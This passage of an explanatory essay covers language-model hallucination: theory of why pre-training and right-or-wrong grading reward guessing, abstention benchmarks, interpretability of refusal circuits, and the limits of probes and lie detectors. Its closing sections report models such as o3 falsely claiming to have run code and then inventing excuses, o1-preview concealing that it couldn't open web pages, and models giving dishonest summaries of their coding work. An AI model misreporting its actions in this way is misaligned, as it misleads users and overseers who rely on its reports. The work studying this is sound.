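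Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and his colleagues explain such answers with a statistical argument about pre-training and a separate argument about how developers grade models. Neither argument depends on an assumption about what a model wants. Vempala, one of the colleagues, describes the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

### How true text can produce false statements

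The statistical argument starts from a task that looks easier than writing. Someone receives a list of plausible statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them falsehoods picked at random, and has to sort the true from the false. A *base model*, which is the model as pre-training leaves it, can do this without any changes, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E plausible falsehoods in all, the sorter accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and rejects the others. Kalai and colleagues prove that

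model's error rate ≥ 2 × sorter's error rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of true statements, and δ measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

Suppose the sorter accepts a tenth of the falsehoods. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than a tenth of what it writes. Suppose the sorter also rejects a tenth of the true statements, counted by how often they occur. A calibrated model then puts about a tenth of its probability on rejected statements. Few of these are true, and each true one has a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all of that tenth goes to other falsehoods. In total, the model is wrong at least about a fifth of the time, which is twice the sorter's error rate.

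This result is informative only if falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model is well calibrated. Birthdays have 364 wrong dates for every right one. Pre-training tends to produce calibrated models, because training would keep adjusting any model that could improve its predictions simply by scaling the probabilities of accepted statements up or down. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no false statements. Real text contains plenty, which makes the problem worse, but surprisingly, a model could learn from only true sentences and still write false ones.

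The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that always said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, and neither would a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and declined all other questions. Both avoid hallucinating because they don't reproduce the distribution of the training text, as pre-training rewards models for doing.

### Facts that appear only once

Sorting is hardest where there is no pattern to learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of photographs of pets. A program can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no amount of training will let it label them with the pet's birthday. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns they can learn, but the birthdays of obscure people, like those of pets, have none.

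Kalai and colleagues can quantify the errors on facts like these. The *singleton rate* is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of training examples. If ten sentences about birthdays include five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two other people, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20 per cent. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. If a fifth of the sentences so far were about people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of future sentences will probably be about somebody new, whose birthday the model has no information about.

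The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, and that there is only one way to write it. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the model's error rate is then at least

singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. Take a singleton rate of 20 per cent and perfect calibration. With a million training examples the bound is only about 7.7 per cent, because the third term alone subtracts nearly 12 points. With a hundred million it is about 18 per cent. Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb, that a singleton rate of 20 per cent means hallucinating on at least 20 per cent of birthdays, is the limit for very large collections of text. They also show that an efficient method can get down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible for a calibrated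 model.

A calibrated base model can output "I don't know", but only about as often as such statements appear in its training text. Obituary writers don't usually mention a birthday just to say they don't know it.

The theorem defines a fact narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that the source of the documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but its proofs still assume that everything in the training text is valid. They therefore show how fitting text can produce errors, but don't address how a model might check a claim against the world.

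Models also give false answers for reasons other than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working, spells the word letter by letter and correctly finds one. V3's error is a capability failure, and writing out the steps is a known remedy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that models repeat common human misconceptions, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a random guess.

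Where the statistical argument does apply, it undermines the inference that a system has no goals because it gives false answers. The argument doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on any particular kind of network. Someone who badly wants to get Kalai's birthday right, but has never seen it and has to name a date as often as other writers do, will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A system with no goals would be wrong just as often.

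### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to stop guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a reasonable answer that contains an invented detail.

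The remedy they propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1−t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. When t is 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess that is 60 per cent likely to be right is worth 0.6 under plain grading. Under the new rule it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should decline.

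| Chance of being right | Plain grading | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues propose also announcing the penalty and building it into the benchmarks that developers already compete on. If the penalty is unannounced, a cautious model and a bold one each do well under some scoring rule, and nobody can say which is better. Announcing it lets the same model be bold at t = 0.5 and cautious at t = 0.9. The paper's peer-reviewed successor, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the argument. It calls such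 tests "open rubric" evaluations and says they test whether a model adjusts how often it abstains to the stated stakes.

The argument is weakest where it connects benchmarks to training. A leaderboard doesn't change a model's weights, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. It blames developers who build models to do well on those evaluations. That is plausible, but nothing prevents a developer from rewarding abstention in training and accepting a slightly lower place on the leaderboard.

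OpenAI seems to have accepted such a trade itself. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model declined 1 per cent of the questions, and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini ahead. But if each wrong answer lost 3 points, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

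### How often current models invent answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test that penalises guessing. Models answer 6,000 difficult questions from memory, on subjects such as law, health and software. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A separate *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get fully right, which also include those it answers partially or not at all. A rate of 90 per cent means that the model answered wrongly on nine in ten of those questions, not nine in ten of the whole test.

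In late 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The models that knew more did not necessarily guess less. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that the Google model had a hallucination rate of 91 per cent, although it was among the most accurate tested. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked first for accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, with 57 per cent right, but third overall with a score of 20, which means it got about 37 per cent wrong. In June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog, quoted hallucination rates from the leaderboard of 94 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86 for GPT-5.5, 36 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28 for GLM-5.2. All these models had the same instruction to abstain when unsure.

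The latest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a harder set that leaves out the questions most models could answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Those figures imply that it gets about 59 per cent of the questions right and 5 per cent wrong, and gives no full answer to more than a third. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more right, 68 per cent, but its score of 46 implies that it gets 22 per cent wrong and leaves only about a tenth without a full answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Argon is not in the top three overall, so it must get fewer than half the questions right.

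Scores rose a lot in a year, but not always because models became more willing to admit ignorance. The best model in late 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 36 per cent right and about 31 per cent wrong. On the September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which still used the older question set, Fable 5.1 got 67 per cent right and about 24 per cent wrong. It made fewer errors because it knew more. On the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer about 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 49 per cent for the older model. Part of that increase may be because the questions it missed are presumably harder, and perhaps easier to get wrong without noticing.

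The test exaggerates how often people will meet invented answers, because its questions are deliberately difficult and most chatbots can now search. Kalai and colleagues reply that plain grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. Some kinds of invention have nevertheless become much rarer. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports an analysis of 50 behaviours that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025. When the original prompts were given to 20 models from mid-2024 onwards, nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared, and invented references were almost or entirely gone in the newest models. The analysis is a blog post that hasn't been peer reviewed, but it is evidence against treating fake citations, the standard example in this debate, as a permanent feature of language models.

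Improvements in accuracy can also reverse. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's safety document, that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the model from August. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, so the size of the change is hard to determine.

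### What changes when abstention earns something

Two models with the same knowledge can behave very differently when asked about things they don't know. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each accurately described 38.8 per cent of the things they were asked about, but Gemma hallucinated on 58.67 per cent and Llama on 30 per cent, because Llama declined far more often. This looks like a difference in propensity. It could also involve a difference in ability if Llama is better at recognising what it knows, but a model can decline more often without that skill.

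Several teams have changed this propensity by changing the reward. The usual method gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty of −λ for a wrong answer, so training favours answering when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier systems of this kind. TruthRL sets λ to 1, which puts the threshold at 50 per cent, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of λ. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directly giving a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduces wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

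Too much caution makes a model useless. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the September leaderboard, at 1 per cent. OpenAI notes in its summary that knowing one's limits can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge how reliable its answer is.

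Changing the reward readily reduces invented answers, so at least part of the failure is a learned tendency to answer, not just the noise of a system that couldn't do anything else.

### A misalignment or a sensible strategy

*If Anyone Builds It* calls hallucination both a limitation and a misalignment, and Kalai and colleagues' arguments support both claims. The limitation is that DeepSeek-V3 apparently didn't have Kalai's birthday, and it showed misalignment by giving a date anyway, although the user had asked it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares's lawyer example and the obituaries that never include "I don't know" both illustrate the pressure from imitation. Right-or-wrong grading adds a different pressure, which would exist even if the model had never imitated anyone.

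In another footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that post-training could fix hallucinations in theory, but say that in practice training for user satisfaction makes models flatter people while they continue to hallucinate. They wrote this in mid-2025, and their view of hallucinations now looks too pessimistic, given the decline in invented references and what rewarding models for abstaining can do. The remark about flattery has held up better. The analysis that found invented references nearly gone also found that newer models approve of users' preferences more often than older ones did.

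In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the writer Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argues that the word "hallucination" makes models' invented facts seem stranger than they are. At school he guessed on multiple-choice questions when he didn't know the answer. He never wrote "John Smith" for every historical figure he couldn't name, although this might have earned him about one extra point over his whole school career. Nor did he invent an essay on the cotton gin with a fake source, because a one-in-a-million chance of a better grade wasn't worth the embarrassment. A model has no embarrassment to deter it, and it has in effect taken the class a hundred trillion times, so even its wildest guesses have sometimes been rewarded. Alexander thinks we should instead ask why models ever admit ignorance, and he answers that companies train them to.

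Alexander aims this at people who treat hallucination as proof of blind pattern-matching, and it works well against them, because a goal-directed student would also guess under the same rules. But he goes further, writing that AIs are "smart enough to understand the game they're actually playing". He nearly called the post "Lies, Not Hallucinations", partly because of research on deception-related features inside models, but dropped the title because the model has no better answer to hide.

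The analogy with an exam fits pre-training badly. Alexander says that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones, but in pre-training the model never has to commit to an answer. It is scored on the probability it gave to the real next token, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model that puts all its probability on 30 September gets a perfect score one time in 365 and an unlimited penalty the rest of the time. It does best by giving each date about 1/365, which accurately reflects its ignorance. The guess comes later, when software picks one of the dates and it appears in the text as if it were known. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. The exam analogy fits reinforcement learning much better, because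 there the model produces whole answers and is scored on them.

### A score that nothing in the model represents

Even if right-or-wrong grading did shape DeepSeek-V3's habit of answering, the model may not represent the score. Consider two students who fill in every blank on an exam. Anna has worked out that a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn something. Ben's teachers complained about blanks for ten years, and he now fills them in without thinking about marks. On an ordinary exam, nobody could tell the two apart. If the next exam deducts 3 points for each wrong answer, Anna leaves the hard questions blank and Ben fills them in as usual.

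An open-rubric evaluation is this kind of exam. It keeps the questions the same and changes the stakes, so it tests whether the model is pursuing a score. Published scores already provide a crude version of this test. Every model that takes AA-Omniscience is told that abstaining is better than being wrong, and DeepSeek V4 Pro still gave a wrong answer to 94 per cent of the questions it couldn't get right. That resembles Ben's behaviour, unless the model couldn't tell which answers it knew. The birthdays fit Ben too. Nobody was grading DeepSeek-V3 when Kalai's team opened the app, and the user had asked it not to answer if in doubt, so a system pursuing a score had nothing to gain from a guess. Someone who thinks the model is like Alexander could reply that it took the question for a test, but we would need independent evidence of that.

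The methods for rewarding abstention show that caution doesn't require a represented score either. A model trained under one fixed penalty can learn a threshold for answering without representing points or penalties. Reinforced Hesitation needs a new model for each penalty for this reason. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* instead trains one model to follow whatever target its prompt contains. Such a model must at least register the target and let it affect whether it answers. That makes it a better candidate for having a goal, though an instructed one. But it could instead have learned a simple link between large numbers in the rubric and the words "I don't know". A rubric in unfamiliar terms, such as one that expressed the penalty for a mistake as a patient's extra days in hospital, would help to separate these possibilities.

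If the score shaped the behaviour but isn't represented anywhere in the model, "misalignment" is still a fair word for the gap between what training favoured and what users want. The gap can do harm, as lawyers who filed invented cases have found. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that such gaps would have huge consequences in smarter systems, but this is easiest to see in a system that pursues the unwanted outcome and finds new ways to reach it. Ben's habit doesn't do that. It misfires when the rules change, and a teacher can train it out of him by marking differently for long enough. Anna is harder to predict, because she'll stop guessing as soon as it stops earning her marks, and she may use another way to get them if she finds one.

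## A paper credited to the wrong author: what happens inside the model

Researchers can look inside a language model while it guesses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did so in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who helped run the study, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

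Karpathy works on deep learning, so a famous deep-learning paper was a reasonable guess once the model had begun to answer. It is harder to explain why the model answered at all, since it had declined to answer the same question about Batson.

Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network that approximates the model's calculations with 30 million *features*, units that often respond to a single recognisable idea, such as a city or a sport. For a given prompt, they can trace which features raise or lower the activity of others on the way to the answer. The trace describes only the substitute, so they test it on the original model by turning groups of features up or down and seeing how the output changes.

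### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" explains the mechanism using examples about sport. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball, because a sentence like that usually ends with a sport. If a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model declines to answer, because Anthropic has trained it not to guess when it responds as the assistant.

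In the chat, features connected with sport still push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The chat format activates this group whatever the question, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to the effect, and they also seem to activate by default whenever a name appears.

Michael Jordan's name activates features connected with Jordan, which in turn activate features that Lindsey and colleagues label "known answer" and "known entity". These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". Batson's name activates none of the known-answer features. Karpathy's activates several, though more weakly than Jordan's does, and they suppress the refusal. Recognising the name apparently had the same effect as having the answer, although the model had no paper by Karpathy to offer.

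The researchers could switch refusal and invention on and off by changing the activity of these features:

| Question | Usual answer | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | More "known answer" activity | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Batson's paper | Declines | More "known answer" activity | Invents an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Names the wrong paper | Much less "known answer" activity | Eventually declines |
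| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Less "known answer" activity | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | More "unknown name" activity | Still no refusal |

The last result surprised Lindsey and colleagues. If unfamiliar-name features promote refusal, turning them up should have made the model decline to answer about Jordan, but it didn't. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. The researchers infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. They add that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successes. So the circuit contributes to some invented answers in one model, but nobody knows what share of hallucinations it accounts for.

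### The same signal in other models

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature responded to known things of all four kinds, and another to unknown ones. The second feature responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

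The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown things to the chat version of the smaller Gemma model. When they turned up the unknown-entity feature, the model refused almost all of them, and the same change made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer activate that feature, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. As in the Claude experiments, the added activity had to be large, about twice the size of the model's normal internal activity. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

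The features affect how the model retrieves facts as well as whether it refuses. Some of its attention heads carry information about a name to the place where the answer will appear. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made these heads draw less on the name, even when the name was familiar. The signal therefore comes before the model has retrieved the particular fact. This may be how the Karpathy error arises, because the model can treat a name as familiar before the requested fact turns out to be missing.

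Ferrando and colleagues found the features by studying the base model, yet changing them altered refusals in the chat model. Post-training probably connected this existing mechanism to the words "I don't have access to that information". The connection isn't very good. When the researchers asked Gemma directly whether it was sure it knew something, it leaned towards "yes" even for things it knew nothing about.

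This circuit only compares a name with what the model has learned, so it doesn't check a statement against the world. But it counts against Bown's claim that the same process produces true and false answers.

### Probes and what they pick up

The circuit concerns whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether an answer will be right. To look for a more direct signal, researchers use a small classifier called a *probe*. They collect answers they already know to be right or wrong, record the model's internal activity at a chosen point as a list of numbers, and train the probe to predict from those numbers whether an answer is right. If the probe succeeds on new answers, the activity contains information about correctness, though the model may not use it.

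In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed four models from the Mistral and Llama families on ten sets of questions. They found that the signal of whether an answer is correct is strongest at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Given a right and a wrong answer to general-knowledge questions, a probe reading that spot in one Mistral model ranked the right one higher 85 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50. Using the probability the model gave to its own words achieved 75 per cent. In one Llama model the gap was smaller, 83 against 79.

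The researchers also had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. On questions where the model mostly gave a wrong answer or switched between two, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases. So the model's activity contained information that favoured the right answer even when its output didn't. But the researchers had trained the probe on correct and incorrect answers to the same kind of question, so the probe may have combined clues that the model never combines.

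A probe trained on one set of questions usually did no better on another set than the model's own word probabilities, unless both sets needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific signals of truth and no universal one. The probes were good at identifying questions to which the model gave many different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, but much worse at identifying those to which it kept giving the same wrong answer. Apparently, the model's internal activity is much the same when it repeats a consistent falsehood as when it states a truth.

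Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already given a reason to doubt that probes detect truth at all. They used Azaria and Mitchell's method to train probes on simple true and false statements, with a Llama model of 33 billion parameters. On scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun", the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time. When the researchers negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

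A probe that detected truth should still work when a sentence contains the word "doesn't". One that detected whether the words in a sentence usually go together would fail in this way, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together equally well in the false sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim to know what the probes had learned, only that it matched truth in the training sentences and stopped matching it in slightly different ones. They also don't conclude that models have no beliefs. They expect many systems to track the truth because this helps them accomplish other things, and they consider it an open empirical question whether language models do.

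Later results have mostly supported the sceptics. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes most of the best detectors' performance to spurious correlations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three flawed assumptions behind existing probes and propose one that sorts statements into more than two classes. *Ghost Tracks* reports preliminary evidence for a different kind of signal. When a model gives a factual answer, one internal candidate tends to dominate, whereas when it hallucinates, several compete without a clear winner. That would fit the three birthdays, but it can't explain every hallucination, because some wrong answers come with hardly any competition.

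### Not knowing, and knowing but answering wrongly

Claude's answer about Karpathy looks like ignorance, and a search engine might help with that kind of error. A model can also give a false answer to a question it normally gets right. That error needs a different explanation and a different remedy, because the model already has what it needs to answer correctly.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, using a method from *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024). They kept only questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them in a different setting and looked for ones it now got wrong. The two settings were a child politely asking for help with the tricky parts of a school project, and two students, Alice and Bob, preparing for a hard test.

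The researchers measured certainty from the model's output, using the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the runner-up, and how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers still scored above the threshold. In the child setting, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors began with a token it had given a probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth of errors began with a token given at least 0.9, which fits the earlier evidence that post-training damages calibration.

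The same questions produced these confident errors in both settings more often than they would if the errors were just noise. For one Llama model, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27 per cent, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4 per cent.

Errors in the Alice and Bob setting are harder to interpret than those in the child setting. The text describes Alice as the smarter of the two, says that guessing is better than leaving a blank, and then has Alice ask the questions while Bob "will try his best". A model that continues this text is writing Bob's answers, and a confident mistake may suit Bob even if the model could have given the right answer. The polite child gives the model no such reason to answer badly, so at least some of the errors need another explanation.

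"Certainty" here means only that the output process gave the wrong word a high probability. There may still be a conflicting signal deeper in the model, like the signals Orgad and colleagues used to choose better answers. But such cases show that we can't assume a model has doubts whenever it says something false, even when the right answer is available to it.

### Do hallucinations look like lies from the inside?

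Alexander assumes something close to this in his Astral Codex Ten post on shameless guesses. He writes that researchers who observe an AI while it hallucinates see features related to deception, so that it "fails an AI lie detector test". He takes this as evidence that the AI knows what it is doing, like a student who knows he is bluffing. If he is right, an invented citation is much better evidence of an aim than the Karpathy circuit suggests, because bluffing means trying to get away with something.

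Alexander doesn't name the researchers or describe their experiment, so we can't tell from his post what they measured. How they identified the features matters a great deal. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) illustrates a common method, which compares a model's activity under deceptive, truthful and neutral instructions. Any feature whose activity differs under deceptive instructions is a candidate deception feature. But a model that follows an order to deceive is also producing false sentences, inventing details and playing a part. A feature that responds to any of these would get the same label, and it could easily be active when a model makes up a paper without deceiving anyone.

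von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to separate some of these possibilities. They had three models speak as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They then tested eight existing lie-detection probes. Many failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers both came from the same character. One of the researchers, Lennart Bürger, had co-written a 2024 paper on lie detection called *Truth Is Universal*, which makes the result more striking. The team now calls for training data in which truth doesn't go together with other concepts, which is much the same complaint that Levinstein and Herrmann made in 2023.

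It is also hard to find a genuine lie to test a detector on. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and confirmed those beliefs by reading the models' chains of thought. Four detectors had worked on models that were only prompted to lie, and worked better on more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse. Another AI system that read the chain of thought still did well, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

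Some direct evidence suggests that deception and hallucination differ internally. *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) describes classifiers that told the two apart with 81 per cent accuracy. However, in about three-quarters of the deceptive cases, other prompts could get the correct answer out of the model, and much of the internal difference depended on whether the model contained the relevant knowledge. Alexander could accept all this, because he already grants that the model has no better answer to hide and claims only that it registers that it is bluffing.

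A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives another reason to doubt that claim, citing two brain-imaging studies in which activity differed between true and false memories. People endorsed both kinds equally and didn't know which were false. By analogy, a detectable difference between a model's true and false answers doesn't show that the model knows which is which, let alone that it means to mislead.

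Models can also deceive without stating anything false, and Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some do so reliably. In a post about its own lie detectors, Anthropic points out that a detector scores only assertions, so a model can conceal a good deal by leaving things out. A reliable detector of falsehood would therefore still be a poor detector of the intent that Alexander has in mind.

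### If a model registers doubt and answers anyway

The misfiring name signal explains the Karpathy answer without assuming that Claude 3.5 Haiku had a goal, but it doesn't show that the model had none. A system that badly wanted to give a correct citation would make the same mistake if it judged whether it knew one by whether the author's name was familiar. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, this looks like a case of not noticing rather than not caring.

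If a model registered doubt but still made the claim, that would need a further explanation. Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override ones favouring truth, which again requires no goal. Or the doubt might not affect the output, as seems to happen when Gemma leans towards "yes" about unfamiliar things. But the model might also be pursuing a goal, such as satisfying the user, that a confident answer serves better than an honest one.

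Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing the stakes, as in the exam that separates Anna from Ben, but only if they could confirm that the model's uncertainty stayed the same. They would need a probe that still works when the instructions change, and existing probes tend not to.

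## Claiming to have run code: lie, bullshit or guess

A model can also say false things about what it has just done. Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies AI systems, described a case in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025). OpenAI had given the lab early access to o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The model had no tool for running programs in these tests, but it often said it had run one. It told one user that it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer.

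Another user asked o3 for a large prime number. It supplied one and said it had tested the number with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 said it had copied the number incorrectly. The user asked for the correct number, and o3 said it had already closed the program and couldn't recover it.

Transluce's researchers first noticed this behaviour in their own conversations with o3. They then had another language model hold many more, steering o3 towards claims about actions it couldn't take, and used software to look for patterns in the transcripts. When they compared OpenAI models, the reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and o3) falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. Because the questioner was trying to elicit false claims, the comparison is better evidence of which models are worse than of how often an ordinary user would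 meet the problem.

The lab had no access to o3's training, so it could only offer hypotheses. Some apply to any chatbot, such as rewards for answers that raters like but can't check. Others are specific to reasoning models. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model gets no reward for admitting that it can't do a task, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe. A model that trained with a code tool may also go on reporting results when the tool is missing. The most interesting hypothesis is that o3 stands by its claim to have run code because it can't look back at its reasoning, which OpenAI's software discards after each turn. When a user asks how it got a number, o3 has only the visible conversation, in which it has already said that it ran a program.

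That can't explain a false claim in a model's first answer, when the reasoning is still available. The Verge's *OpenAI's new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes an example from o1-preview, an earlier model in the series. OpenAI's researchers asked it for a brownie recipe with online references. In its chain of thought, the model acknowledged that it couldn't open web pages, but it didn't tell them.

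### False claims of completed work in later models

Developers now test for this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, such as a model claiming checks it never made or tools it didn't have. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, models were asked questions that would normally need a web search, but had no search tool. Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions its products normally use to discourage such claims, so neither ratio describes what customers see.

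Anthropic's models have improved too, though not steadily. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's test results, gives figures for prompts that call for tools a model lacks. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided inventing anything in 35.1 per cent of cases, the newer Opus 4.6 in only 26 per cent, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in 84.8 per cent. The earlier models often wrote out a fake command and a fake result, as if a real computer had returned it. Mythos Preview wrote that it didn't have the tool and suggested an alternative.

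Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites figures from Anthropic that show a similar change in how honestly models summarise their own coding work. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries 65.2 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5 did so 4.6 per cent of the time. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

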